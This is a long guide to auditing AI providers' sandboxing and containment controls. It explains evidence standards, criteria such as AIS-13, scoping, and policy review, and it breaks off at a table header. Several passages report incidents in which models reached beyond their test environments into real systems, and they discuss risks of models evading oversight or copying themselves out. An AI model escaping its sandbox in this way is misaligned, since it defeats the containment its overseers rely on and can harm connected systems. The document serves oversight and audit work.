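# Evidence standards for auditing AI providers' sandboxing and containment controls

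## What sandboxing controls are and what counts as audit evidence

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI model, tool or agent running in it can reach or change. AI providers, the companies that develop models and run them for customers, need sandboxes because current models can work as agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as writing and running programs, editing files, opening web pages and logging in to other systems. A sandbox should contain the damage from a mistake or unwanted action, which could otherwise affect anything the machine is connected to.

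Containment control, the broader term, covers any technical or organisational measure meant to keep an AI system inside its permitted environment. Examples include the sandbox itself, a rule that two engineers must approve every new network connection, and a person on duty who can stop a run.

In an audit of these controls, someone other than the engineers who built them gathers evidence that they exist and work. Containment failed at AI companies in 2026, so a provider's own assurance that its sandboxes are sound is weak evidence. The methods for gathering stronger evidence come mostly from financial auditing and partly from how US government agencies assess the security of their computer systems.

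### The layers of a sandbox

Engineers build a sandbox out of several mechanisms, and each restricts something different.

The innermost layer separates the running program from everything else on the machine. A container, the lightest common form, gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with other containers. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. For still more separation, a provider can set aside a physical machine. An auditor needs to know which of these a provider uses, because a single flaw in a shared operating system can undo the separation between all the containers on it.

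Sandboxing controls also limit outbound access, meaning the network connections that a program inside the sandbox can open to systems outside it. The strictest setting blocks all of them. Often the provider instead permits a short list of destinations, each a deliberate exception to the sandbox's isolation, because the work inside needs outside software or data.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove that it may access another system. They are easy to overlook, but a sandbox with no internet access is much less isolated than its network settings suggest if it holds a key that gives broad access to the company's internal storage. Careful engineers issue credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what the task requires.

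Limits on file access determine which folders the program can read, which it can change, and whether anything it writes is kept after the run ends. Resource limits cap processor time, memory, running time and sometimes spending. They mainly stop a runaway program from using up resources that other programs need, and do little to keep a model from accessing data.

Logging records which connections the program attempted, which files it opened and which commands it ran, but it does not restrict the program. For a model, the log usually includes the transcript, which is the recorded sequence of the model's outputs and actions in one run. Without logs, nobody could establish afterwards whether the other layers had contained the program. A log is of little use if the program being monitored can edit it, so where logs are stored is part of the design.

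### Where providers use them

The most familiar use of sandboxing is running tools and code. When a user asks a chatbot to draw a chart from a spreadsheet, the model writes a short program, and the provider runs that program in a temporary sandbox. The provider cannot vet the program beforehand, and the spreadsheet may contain text planted to mislead the model.

Customer workloads also need isolation. A business that pays for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on the business's own data) needs barriers separating its data from the provider's other systems and from other customers' data. In the provider's own training runs, models practise tasks by trial and error, so a coding model executes enormous numbers of programs that no person has read.

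The last setting is the evaluation environment, a sandbox in which a model is tested before release. Testers often switch off some safeguards to see everything the model is able to do, since a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model declines to try. The containment controls then matter more, because the model is less likely to restrain itself. All these settings belong in one inventory under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote for auditors of companies that build models.

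### One control, taken apart

If a provider's policy includes the sentence "evaluation sandboxes have no internet access", an auditor treats it as a criterion, meaning a stated requirement against which to judge a control. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) describes criteria as the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating a subject. ISAE 3000 is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance about anything other than past financial results, and auditors in many countries follow the board's standards.

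The control is whatever makes the sentence true. Here it might be a network rule that drops all outbound traffic, together with a template that engineers must use to create every new evaluation sandbox. The control owner is the person accountable for designing, running and maintaining it, perhaps the head of the evaluation infrastructure team. The owner need not be the engineer who wrote the rule, who may have left the company.

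Auditors then ask two questions about the control. The first, design effectiveness, is whether the control would meet its purpose if it ran as described. For example, the network rule might block the internet but let sandboxes reach an internal server whose internet connection programs in the sandbox can use. The design would then fail even though every setting matched the documentation. The criterion also has a gap, because the policy's one sentence doesn't specify whether an indirect route counts as "internet access".

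Operating effectiveness is whether the control ran as described throughout the audit period. Suppose the design is sound, but in June an engineer lifted the rule for two days to install software. An auditor who checks the settings in September will find the rule in place, even though the control did not operate effectively in June and a model may have run in the open sandbox during those two days. A control can also fail in design alone, as when a badly designed rule runs as described all year.

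Internal auditors work inside the provider and report to its management or board. They evaluate the provider's governance, risk management and controls, and help improve them. External auditors come from another organisation and should have no stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that external auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a leading developer's safety and security claims.

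### The kinds of evidence

The most exact definitions of evidence are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard covers audits of financial statements and the controls behind them. Sandbox auditors do not have to follow it, but its rules need little change to fit their work. ISAE 3000 can apply to a sandbox directly. Competent practitioners who are not accountants may also use it if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

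The IAASB (2026) opened a consultation in August on changes to ISA 500, its evidence standard for financial audits. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records. The final standards are due in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), so the current rules will apply for some time.

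The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, whether it supports or contradicts the company's claims. Four ways of obtaining this evidence matter most for sandboxes.

Inquiry means asking people, orally or in writing. For example, the auditor asks the control owner whether evaluation sandboxes can reach the internet, how the block works and who can lift it. Interviews are the quickest way to learn how a system's parts work together, and often the only way to learn about an undocumented workaround.

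Observation means watching someone perform a process. For example, an auditor might watch an engineer set up a new evaluation sandbox to see whether she uses the approved template. The PCAOB cautions that this evidence covers only the time of the observation, and that people may work differently when they know an auditor is there.

In inspection, the auditor examines documents, settings or records. In the example, these would include the policy, the live network rule, its change history and the approvals for each change. Inspection is the only one of the four methods that can easily show what happened in the past, so it is the natural way to find the two days in June, provided that the change history is complete.

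Reperformance means that the auditor carries out the control or the test independently. The PCAOB's definition covers procedures that company staff originally performed, such as a monthly review of access rights. Staff don't perform an automatic network block, so the auditor instead repeats the test engineers use to check that it works. She starts an evaluation sandbox, tries to open a connection to the outside, and sees whether the attempt fails. This evidence is direct but narrow, because it shows only that one sandbox blocked the connections she tried that day.

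The PCAOB also recognises confirmation, a written reply to the auditor from another party. For sandboxes, that party could be the cloud company that rents machines to the provider.

### Why inquiry is not enough

Under PCAOB standards, asking company personnel does not by itself provide enough evidence to support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. This applies even when staff are honest. A control owner who answers "no, they have no internet access" is usually describing the design in good faith, and may never have heard about what happened in June. He may also be reluctant to find fault with his own work. More interviews do not solve this problem, since colleagues who learned about the system from the same design document will repeat the same error.

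ISAE 3000 contains a related but narrower requirement. If a provider publishes a statement that no evaluation sandbox had internet access in the first half of the year, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner, for the stronger of its two levels of assurance, to evaluate the design of the controls over how the provider prepared that statement and to determine whether the provider has put them in place. For this, the practitioner must do more than ask the staff responsible.

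Neither rule specifies how much evidence an auditor needs beyond inquiry. An interview plus one screenshot is more than inquiry alone, but whether it is enough depends on two further tests.

### Sufficiency and appropriateness

The PCAOB and the IAASB both use "sufficiency" to mean the quantity of audit evidence and "appropriateness" to mean its quality.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk and on the quality of the evidence. A sandbox in which a model with its safeguards off attempts cyberattacks requires more evidence than one in which a chatbot draws charts. Better evidence needs less corroboration, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to make up for poor quality with more evidence of the same kind. For example, if screenshots are weak evidence because the provider chose and supplied them, collecting more of them from the provider does not fix that weakness.

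Appropriate evidence must be relevant and reliable. Relevance is how closely the evidence bears on the point at issue. It depends on whether the procedure tests the control directly, when the auditor carries it out, and how detailed the information is. A certificate that the provider's office network passed a security review may be genuine but irrelevant to evaluation sandboxes. A settings file from September is relevant only to that month. Relevance also depends on where the auditor starts. If she checks each sandbox on the provider's list, she can find open connections in those sandboxes but not sandboxes missing from the list.

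The PCAOB gives some general rules for judging the reliability of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through others, and an original is more reliable than a copy. Information the company produces is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. By these rules, a copy of the network settings that the auditor exports from the live system herself is more reliable than a file an engineer sends her, and both are much more reliable than a screenshot in a slide deck.

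Relying on evidence is difficult in sandbox audits because almost all of it comes from the provider, including the settings, logs, transcripts and list of sandboxes. The PCAOB allows auditors to use such material, but requires them to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, and to judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. A daily count of blocked connections, for example, might be accurate but not detailed enough to show whether one particular run got through.

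External records need similar care when the auditor gets them through the provider. For example, if the provider supplies network records from its cloud company, the auditor has to understand where they came from and how the provider stored and processed them. She then tests whether the provider altered them, or tests the controls that should prevent alteration.

Evidence may conflict, as when the control owner says that nobody lifted the block but a log shows a successful outbound connection on 11 June. Under both standards, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If the control owner was wrong, the auditor needs to recheck his other answers.

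### NIST's three methods

Security assessors use a parallel vocabulary from *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assessing the security and privacy controls it catalogues for federal systems. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the guide for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information, and describes three methods. Examining means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing something; interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups; and testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

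Interview corresponds to inquiry, and examine covers both inspection and observation. Test is closest to reperformance, but it suits automatic controls better than reperformance does because it does not assume that a person performed the control first.

One of Ross and Pillitteri's procedures nearly fits the running example. The assessor determines whether the system denies network traffic by default and allows it only by exception. The assessor can examine policies, design documents, configuration settings and audit records; interview system developers, administrators and the people responsible for the network boundary; and test the mechanisms that manage traffic at that boundary. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An assessor who could not get enough information to decide also records "other than satisfied", so withholding documents does not help a provider.

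NIST gives each method two attributes, *depth* and *coverage*. Depth is how rigorously and in how much detail the assessor applies the method. Coverage is its breadth, meaning which types of item the assessor looks at and how many of each. Both have three levels, rising from basic to focused to comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies worked examples for earlier editions of the guide, explains what the levels mean in practice.

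| Level | Depth: reading documents | Depth: watching activities and mechanisms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Check for required content and obvious errors | Watch whether the thing appears to work as intended | A representative sample |
| Focused | Read more closely, for firmer evidence that the content is there and sound | Add active investigation | The basic sample plus specific items that matter to the objective |
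| Comprehensive | Analyse thoroughly whether the document is correct, complete and consistent | Add thorough, detailed analysis | A larger sample again |

Depth and coverage vary independently, and a report that mentions only one of them can mislead. An assessor could examine the network settings of a single evaluation sandbox line by line, which gives great depth but hardly any coverage, or look briefly at four hundred sandboxes, which gives wide coverage but little depth.

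NIST is more permissive than the PCAOB about how many methods an assessor must use. Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number and let organisations choose whichever methods give them the evidence they need. An assessor could in principle rate the internet block "satisfied" on interviews alone. The PCAOB's rule on inquiry does not allow this, which is a good reason to apply it even in an assessment that otherwise follows NIST.

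### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can reach the wrong conclusion however good the evidence is. The IAASB classifies engagements by how much of that risk the auditor accepts. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor works until the risk is acceptably low and then states an opinion, for instance that evaluation sandboxes had no internet access between January and June. Under limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests the provider's claim is materially wrong.

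Readers can easily read too much into the second wording, because an auditor who has not looked very far can also write "nothing came to our attention". The IAASB requires at least enough work to raise the confidence of the report's intended users by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. An auditor who finds something suspicious, such as the connection on 11 June, must keep investigating until she can conclude either that it probably does not make the claim materially wrong or that it does.

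The two levels of assurance also have different requirements for evidence of operating effectiveness. The IAASB explicitly requires auditors to obtain this evidence only for reasonable assurance, and only if they expect the relevant controls to be working or cannot get enough evidence in any other way. It is hard to see how else they could get enough evidence for a claim about isolation over a past six-month period. A limited-assurance report on the same claim may rest on the policy, some interviews and a check of the current settings, and an auditor who did only that could easily miss a lapse in June.

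## Choosing the criteria and drawing the scope

Reporting that a provider's sandboxes are "secure" tells the reader little, because two competent people can disagree about the same sandbox if one would accept a short list of permitted connections and the other would accept none. Written criteria settle the question before testing starts, let a second auditor repeat the work, and make it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the results. ISAE 3000 lists five qualities that criteria need: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The difficult one for sandboxes is reliability, which means that different practitioners who apply the same criteria in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent conclusions.

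In May 2026, Illinois legislators debated whether to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, defended the requirement by saying that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His defense did not address the lack of standards. For sandboxing, Linero's objection is partly right, because published criteria exist but an auditor has to make them more precise before using them.

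### AIS-13, "AI Sandboxing"

The closest published criterion is AIS-13, "AI Sandboxing", a control in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. It requires providers to "implement sandboxing techniques to execute AI tools and plugins in isolated environments". This is meant to prevent unintended interactions with critical systems or data and to limit lateral movement, the spread of an intruder or a program from one system to the next.

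The alliance's guidelines for auditors of model providers divide the work on AIS-13 into four stages. In the first stage, inquiry with control owners, the auditor interviews the security architects, research scientists and machine-learning engineers responsible for sandboxing. She also obtains the provider's sandboxing policies and documents on how it isolates containers, controls network access, separates the memory of different requests and checks the tools a model can call. She then reviews how the provider keeps one customer's fine-tuning job apart from another's.

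The auditor next obtains and verifies the population. She asks for an inventory of models, the machines that serve them, plugin systems, code interpreters and fine-tuning environments. The inventory must also include training infrastructure and evaluation environments. She compares it with other records, such as architecture diagrams, deployment files and the provider's public announcements of what its models can do. She then rates each item's risk based on its capabilities, access to data and interaction with outside systems, and uses the rating to guide how deeply and how often she examines it.

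To inspect the evidence, she selects a representative sample based on those risk levels and examines each item's isolation mechanisms, resource limits and access controls. She also reviews the provider's security tests, monitoring, customer data protection, plugin vetting and incident procedures. The last heading covers content filtering and alignment techniques. An audit of isolation can leave out most of that, because a content filter affects what a model produces but has little effect on what it can reach.

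At the evaluation and reporting stage, the auditor judges how well the sandboxes isolate models and contain tools, and whether the isolation is proportionate to each model's capabilities and risks. She also considers whether the provider updates its documentation as the models change and learns from tests and incidents.

The guidelines are a useful checklist, but they fall short of a standard. They contain no sample sizes, so "representative" could mean five sandboxes or five hundred. They also contain no threshold for how many failures, or how serious, would mean that a sandbox doesn't work well enough. Two auditors could therefore complete all four stages at the same provider and reach opposite conclusions.

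Most of the test evidence also comes from the provider. At the inspection stage, the auditor reviews evidence from plugin isolation tests and from checks that the code interpreter confines the code it runs. The provider has normally run or commissioned these tests already. The guidelines don't prohibit the auditor from repeating them, but she could finish the stage without trying to open a connection from inside a sandbox.

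The guidelines are inconsistent about what AIS-13 covers. The control text mentions only tools and plugins, the statement of focus beneath it adds models and extensions, and the inventory also includes training and evaluation environments. A provider could argue from the control text that a test in which a model runs commands directly on a machine involves no plugin and so falls outside the control. That would exclude some of the provider's riskiest sandboxes. The auditor can prevent this argument by stating in the criteria, before work begins, that AIS-13 applies to everything in the inventory.

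Outbound access gets little attention. Network access controls are among the documents to read at the first stage, but not among the isolation mechanisms and access controls that the auditor inspects at the third. An auditor who followed the list literally could study a sandbox's container configuration and never look at its network rules. AIS-11, a neighbouring control on security boundaries for agents, does not fill this gap, because for model providers it directs the auditor mainly to the model's own guardrails, such as its refusals, and to documentation and usage monitoring.

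An audit report that cites AIS-13 should name the edition and the role under audit. Version 1.1 of the guidelines came out on 22 June 2026, only four months after the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.0.3 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). A separate document, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, covers companies that build products on top of models. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it has both roles.

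### What other standards add

Four other sets of requirements often come up when a provider and an auditor negotiate criteria. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and SP 800-53A gives methods for assessing them. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Model providers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's security measures apply to the most capable models.

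| Text | Isolation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | A dedicated sandboxing control, AIS-13 | A separate control, A&A-02, requires independent assessments at least once a year |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Controls on traffic at the system's boundary, including blocking by default, and on keeping running processes apart | Independent assessors for systems above the lowest impact level, who may come from inside the organisation |
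| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | No dedicated sandboxing control; the organisation selects controls to suit its own risk assessment | Internal audits are compulsory, but certification by an outside body is optional |
| SOC 2 | General criteria on access and system boundaries; the company describes its own controls | Always, since the report is an outside accountant's |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly protection of model parameters against theft, with sandboxing as one safeguard against a model copying itself out | Outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |

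SP 800-53 is the best supplement to AIS-13 because it deals directly with outbound access. An auditor can check its deny-by-default rule against a live setting. But SP 800-53 does not mention models, so the auditor still has to specify which sandboxes count as the system.

A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to use. Either can be sound without covering evaluation sandboxes, because the company has a large say in which systems and controls it puts forward. In addition, one of the SOC 2 criteria on boundaries concerns threats from outside the system, whereas a containment failure starts inside it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists both documents as evidence of independent assessment and tells auditors to confirm that the scope included training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It doesn't list evaluation environments, so an auditor should add them.

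The outside evaluators in the EU Code mainly measure what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Their report could be excellent evidence about a model without giving any assurance about the sandbox they tested it in.

### Who requires or promises an audit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies committed to internal controls over their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The internal controls should stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI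 had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that administration officials and the companies set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

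These dates put the auditor's appointment a month ahead of the standards. An auditor who starts work in early January may have to agree criteria with the provider from scratch, or wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because third-party audits and other central requirements depend on prerequisites that the blueprint leaves unstated. The accord's language on containment also needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. The December statement refers to models that access systems "in unexpected ways", so a provider could avoid a finding by claiming that it expected the access.

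State law is firmer, but so far only Illinois has made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. The company then publishes a redacted copy. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

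The part of the Act that the auditor checks requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight, but the company decides how to handle both. The Act does not require sandboxes, so the auditor has a clear criterion for evaluation sandboxes only if the company has made a promise about them in its framework. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This could show early which parts of a framework are too vague to check.

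New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without an audit requirement. The original bill included one, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. It can meet that duty without hiring an auditor.

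Attempts to add the requirement continue. In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would have outside verifiers check each year whether a developer had followed its framework (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifiers would also report where the framework needed more clarity and detail, which would partly counter developers' incentive to keep it vague. A proposal for state-licensed audits followed in November, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

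California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers to disclose safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. SB 813 and AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out any audit of AI controls that state law requires. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. These details come from Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which adds that an executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

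Members of Congress are considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). For now, an auditor of sandboxes in the United States mostly works under a contract or a voluntary promise, and the parties write the criteria themselves.

### Which environments and which period

The scope is what the auditor's conclusion covers. A provider can honestly get a clean report by excluding its riskiest environments from the scope, and a reader who sees only the conclusion may not notice.

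The safest way to define the environments is by what happens in them. The scope might cover every sandbox in which a model ran code, used tools, was trained or was tested, whatever the provider calls it. Engineers may call the same kind of machine a testbed, a research cluster or a temporary workspace, and a scope limited to "evaluation sandboxes" would miss those. If the provider wants to exclude some environments, the report should list them and give the reason.

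"Deployed models" is a particularly risky phrase to use in a scope. The Illinois Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation. A scope limited to deployed models in this sense would leave out models still in testing, which often have some safeguards off, and the environments of outside testers who receive a model before release.

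The period needs a start date and an end date. A conclusion "as at 30 June" covers only that day. If the period runs from 1 January to 30 June, the auditor must also look for lapses within it, such as the two days in June when an engineer lifted the network block. The longer period also brings in sandboxes that no longer exist. Many run for only minutes, so a list of those running on the day of the audit would omit nearly all of them. Before agreeing the dates, the auditor should find out how long the provider keeps its network logs and change histories. If it deletes logs after 90 days, she is unlikely to be able to test in July whether the controls worked in January.

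A fixed annual period can also miss the moments of greatest risk, such as when a provider replaces its sandbox software or tests a much more capable model a week after the period ends. Another control in the AI Controls Matrix, A&A-03, addresses this by requiring assessments in response to significant changes as well as on a regular plan. The scope can specify in advance which changes count, such as a new model with markedly better hacking skills or a move to a different cloud company.

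### Including a contractor's controls or leaving them out

Most providers do not run every sandbox themselves. They rent machines from cloud companies and hire specialist firms to test models, sometimes in environments that those firms operate. An outside contractor was involved in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, so these arrangements matter in practice when drawing the scope.

Accountants who write SOC 2 reports have two established ways to treat such a contractor. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the contractor's relevant controls along with the provider's. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes the contractor's controls and instead tests how the provider monitors the contractor. The report describes the contractor's services and the controls that the provider assumes the contractor has.

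Suppose a testing firm runs a provider's hacking evaluations on its own machines. With the inclusive method, the auditor examines the testing firm's network rules and tries to open connections from its sandboxes. This produces much stronger evidence, but the testing firm has to cooperate, and it may refuse to show its systems to a customer's auditor. The provider may have no way to insist unless its contract includes a right of audit.

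With a carve-out, the auditor might read the contract, confirm that the provider reviewed the firm's security in March, and report no exceptions, even though nobody had examined the sandbox where the model ran. Her report would disclose the carve-out, so it would not be false, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for assurance about the evaluations.

A sensible way to choose is to ask who can open the sandbox to the outside. If the testing firm's staff can change the rule for outbound traffic, the audit should include the firm's control over that rule. If the provider sets the rule and a cloud company supplies only the machines, the audit can reasonably carve out the cloud company's controls, provided that the company has its own independent report. The auditor then has to check that the report covers the service the provider uses and the full audit period. If the report ends in March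 and the audit runs to June, for example, three months have no coverage.

The Illinois Act does not specify whether the auditor must test a contractor's own systems. However, the required assessment of internal controls extends to the senior people responsible for implementation by the company, its employees and its contractors, so it is hard to justify ignoring contractors altogether.

### Turning a vague criterion into three testable statements

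The policy sentence "evaluation sandboxes have no internet access" sounds precise until someone tries to test it. Apart from the gap over indirect routes, it does not specify whether a contractor's sandboxes count or whether staff may lift the block for maintenance. An auditor and a provider could replace it with three statements:

1. Whenever a model was running in an evaluation sandbox between 1 January and 30 June 2026, including a sandbox run by a contractor, the sandbox blocked every outbound connection, direct or through another system, except to destinations on the approved list.
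2. Before anyone added a destination to that list or lifted the block, two engineers other than the person asking approved the change in writing and set a time for it to end.
3. The provider logged every outbound connection attempt from these sandboxes in a place that programs inside them could not alter, and a member of staff reviewed every attempt to reach an unapproved destination within 24 hours.

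From each statement, the auditor can tell what evidence she needs and what would count as a failure. For the first, she needs the network settings, their change history, the times of the runs and the results of some connection attempts of her own. For the second, she compares the approval records with the change history to find changes that nobody approved. For the third, she examines the logs, the permissions on the provider's log storage, and the review records.

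Under the original sentence, the provider could call the two days of the June lapse maintenance and the auditor could call them a breach, and neither would be clearly wrong. Under the new wording, the first statement fails if a model was running in the open sandbox on those days and an unapproved connection could get out. The second fails if the engineer acted without the two approvals, even if the sandbox was empty. The third fails if the provider logged nothing, in which case the auditor may be unable to tell whether a model used the opening.

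The two approvals and 24 hours in these statements are choices, not industry standards, and a day is probably too long for a sandbox that holds a highly capable model with its safeguards off. The provider should justify the numbers and the auditor should challenge them before testing begins, because a weak control can pass a lenient criterion. A provider could also satisfy the first statement with four hundred destinations on its approved list. The auditor should therefore also judge the design against the purpose of AIS-13, which is to prevent unintended interactions with critical systems or data. Doing so would also show that none of the three statements covers credentials, which need their own statement.

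## Reviewing sandboxing policies

Once the criteria are agreed, the auditor reads the provider's written rules on isolation. She can learn from these rules that a requirement exists, who is responsible for it, and whether the sandbox would hold if everyone followed them (design effectiveness), but not whether anyone follows them.

### The documents to request

The isolation standard contains the technical rules for every sandbox. The auditor checks that it covers outbound access and credentials, which the Cloud Security Alliance leaves out of its list of policy topics for AIS-13.

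The rules for evaluation environments should state who may switch off a model's safeguards for a test and which extra containment controls then apply. If the provider has no separate rules, the auditor checks whether its general sandboxing standard would be adequate for a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The exception procedure determines who may lift a rule, for how long, and how they record the exception. The auditor asks for the register of exceptions along with the procedure.

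Contractor requirements apply to outside firms that test models or run sandboxes, and the auditor needs the signed contracts as well as the template. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left open an internet connection that should have been closed, and Anthropic promises more rigorous checks on vendors. A good contract states which company closes the network and which one verifies that it is closed.

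The last document is the incident procedure, which covers who can stop a run, whom staff must tell and how quickly. If the procedure was written with only outside attackers in mind, a model that leaves its sandbox may not count as an incident.

The auditor requests every version of these documents that was in force during the audit period. If the period runs from January to June and the provider rewrote a policy in May, the earlier version is the criterion for the first four months.

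### Checking each document

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on secure development and on audit policies list checks that also suit a sandboxing policy. The checks are for version control, formal approval by leadership (for example, the chief technology officer or chief risk officer), an accountable official, and a review at least once a year or after significant changes.

To confirm that a policy was approved, the auditor looks for a record of the sign-off in the document system or a committee's minutes. A name on the title page is weak evidence, since it may have come with the template. The auditor also checks the approval date. If leadership approved the isolation standard in April, engineers may have had only a draft to follow from January to March.

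Version history takes more work to review because companies' summaries of their changes are often incomplete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, which explain how the developers will manage catastrophic risks. Where a developer had published an account of its changes, readers could not have identified 64% of the material changes from it. The accounts mentioned the general class of commitment for slightly more than half of these. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to identify these changes than ones that strengthened a commitment. Claude models did much of the coding of the data and no second person checked it, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the results.

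An expert panel quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

One of Zhu's examples is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of the policy and into a separate compliance document, but its account of the revision did not connect the two documents. An auditor who requested only the policy could easily have concluded that the commitments no longer existed. Zhu also points out that an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

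She can avoid this by using software to produce a redline, a document that marks every difference between the full texts. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a May 2025 case in which Anthropic's main version history did not flag a dropped commitment, although a redline linked from the same page covered the change. Version numbers are also unreliable, since Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the identifier.

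The policy should name an owner, either a person or a post that one person holds. If it names only "the security team", nobody in particular has to explain a breach. The owner also needs enough authority to stop an evaluation that the research team wants to run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises leading companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking clear decision authority.

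To check coverage, the auditor compares the policy's scope clause with the list of environments in the audit and looks for qualifying words. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment of its AI monitoring covers only its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring "most" deployment settings. Both statements may be accurate, but they could leave out the riskiest sandbox.

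Review dates are more useful when compared with the dates on which the provider started testing new models. A policy last reviewed in January may be based on a much weaker model than the one engineers tested in May. The auditor should also ask for comments or minutes from the review, since some document systems let an owner record a review with one click.

### Anthropic's requirements of August 2026

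Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a good document to practise on. The company published it on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had reached real systems from a partner's evaluation environment. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and said it also follows them internally. An auditor could split these practices into eight statements.

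| Testable statement | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
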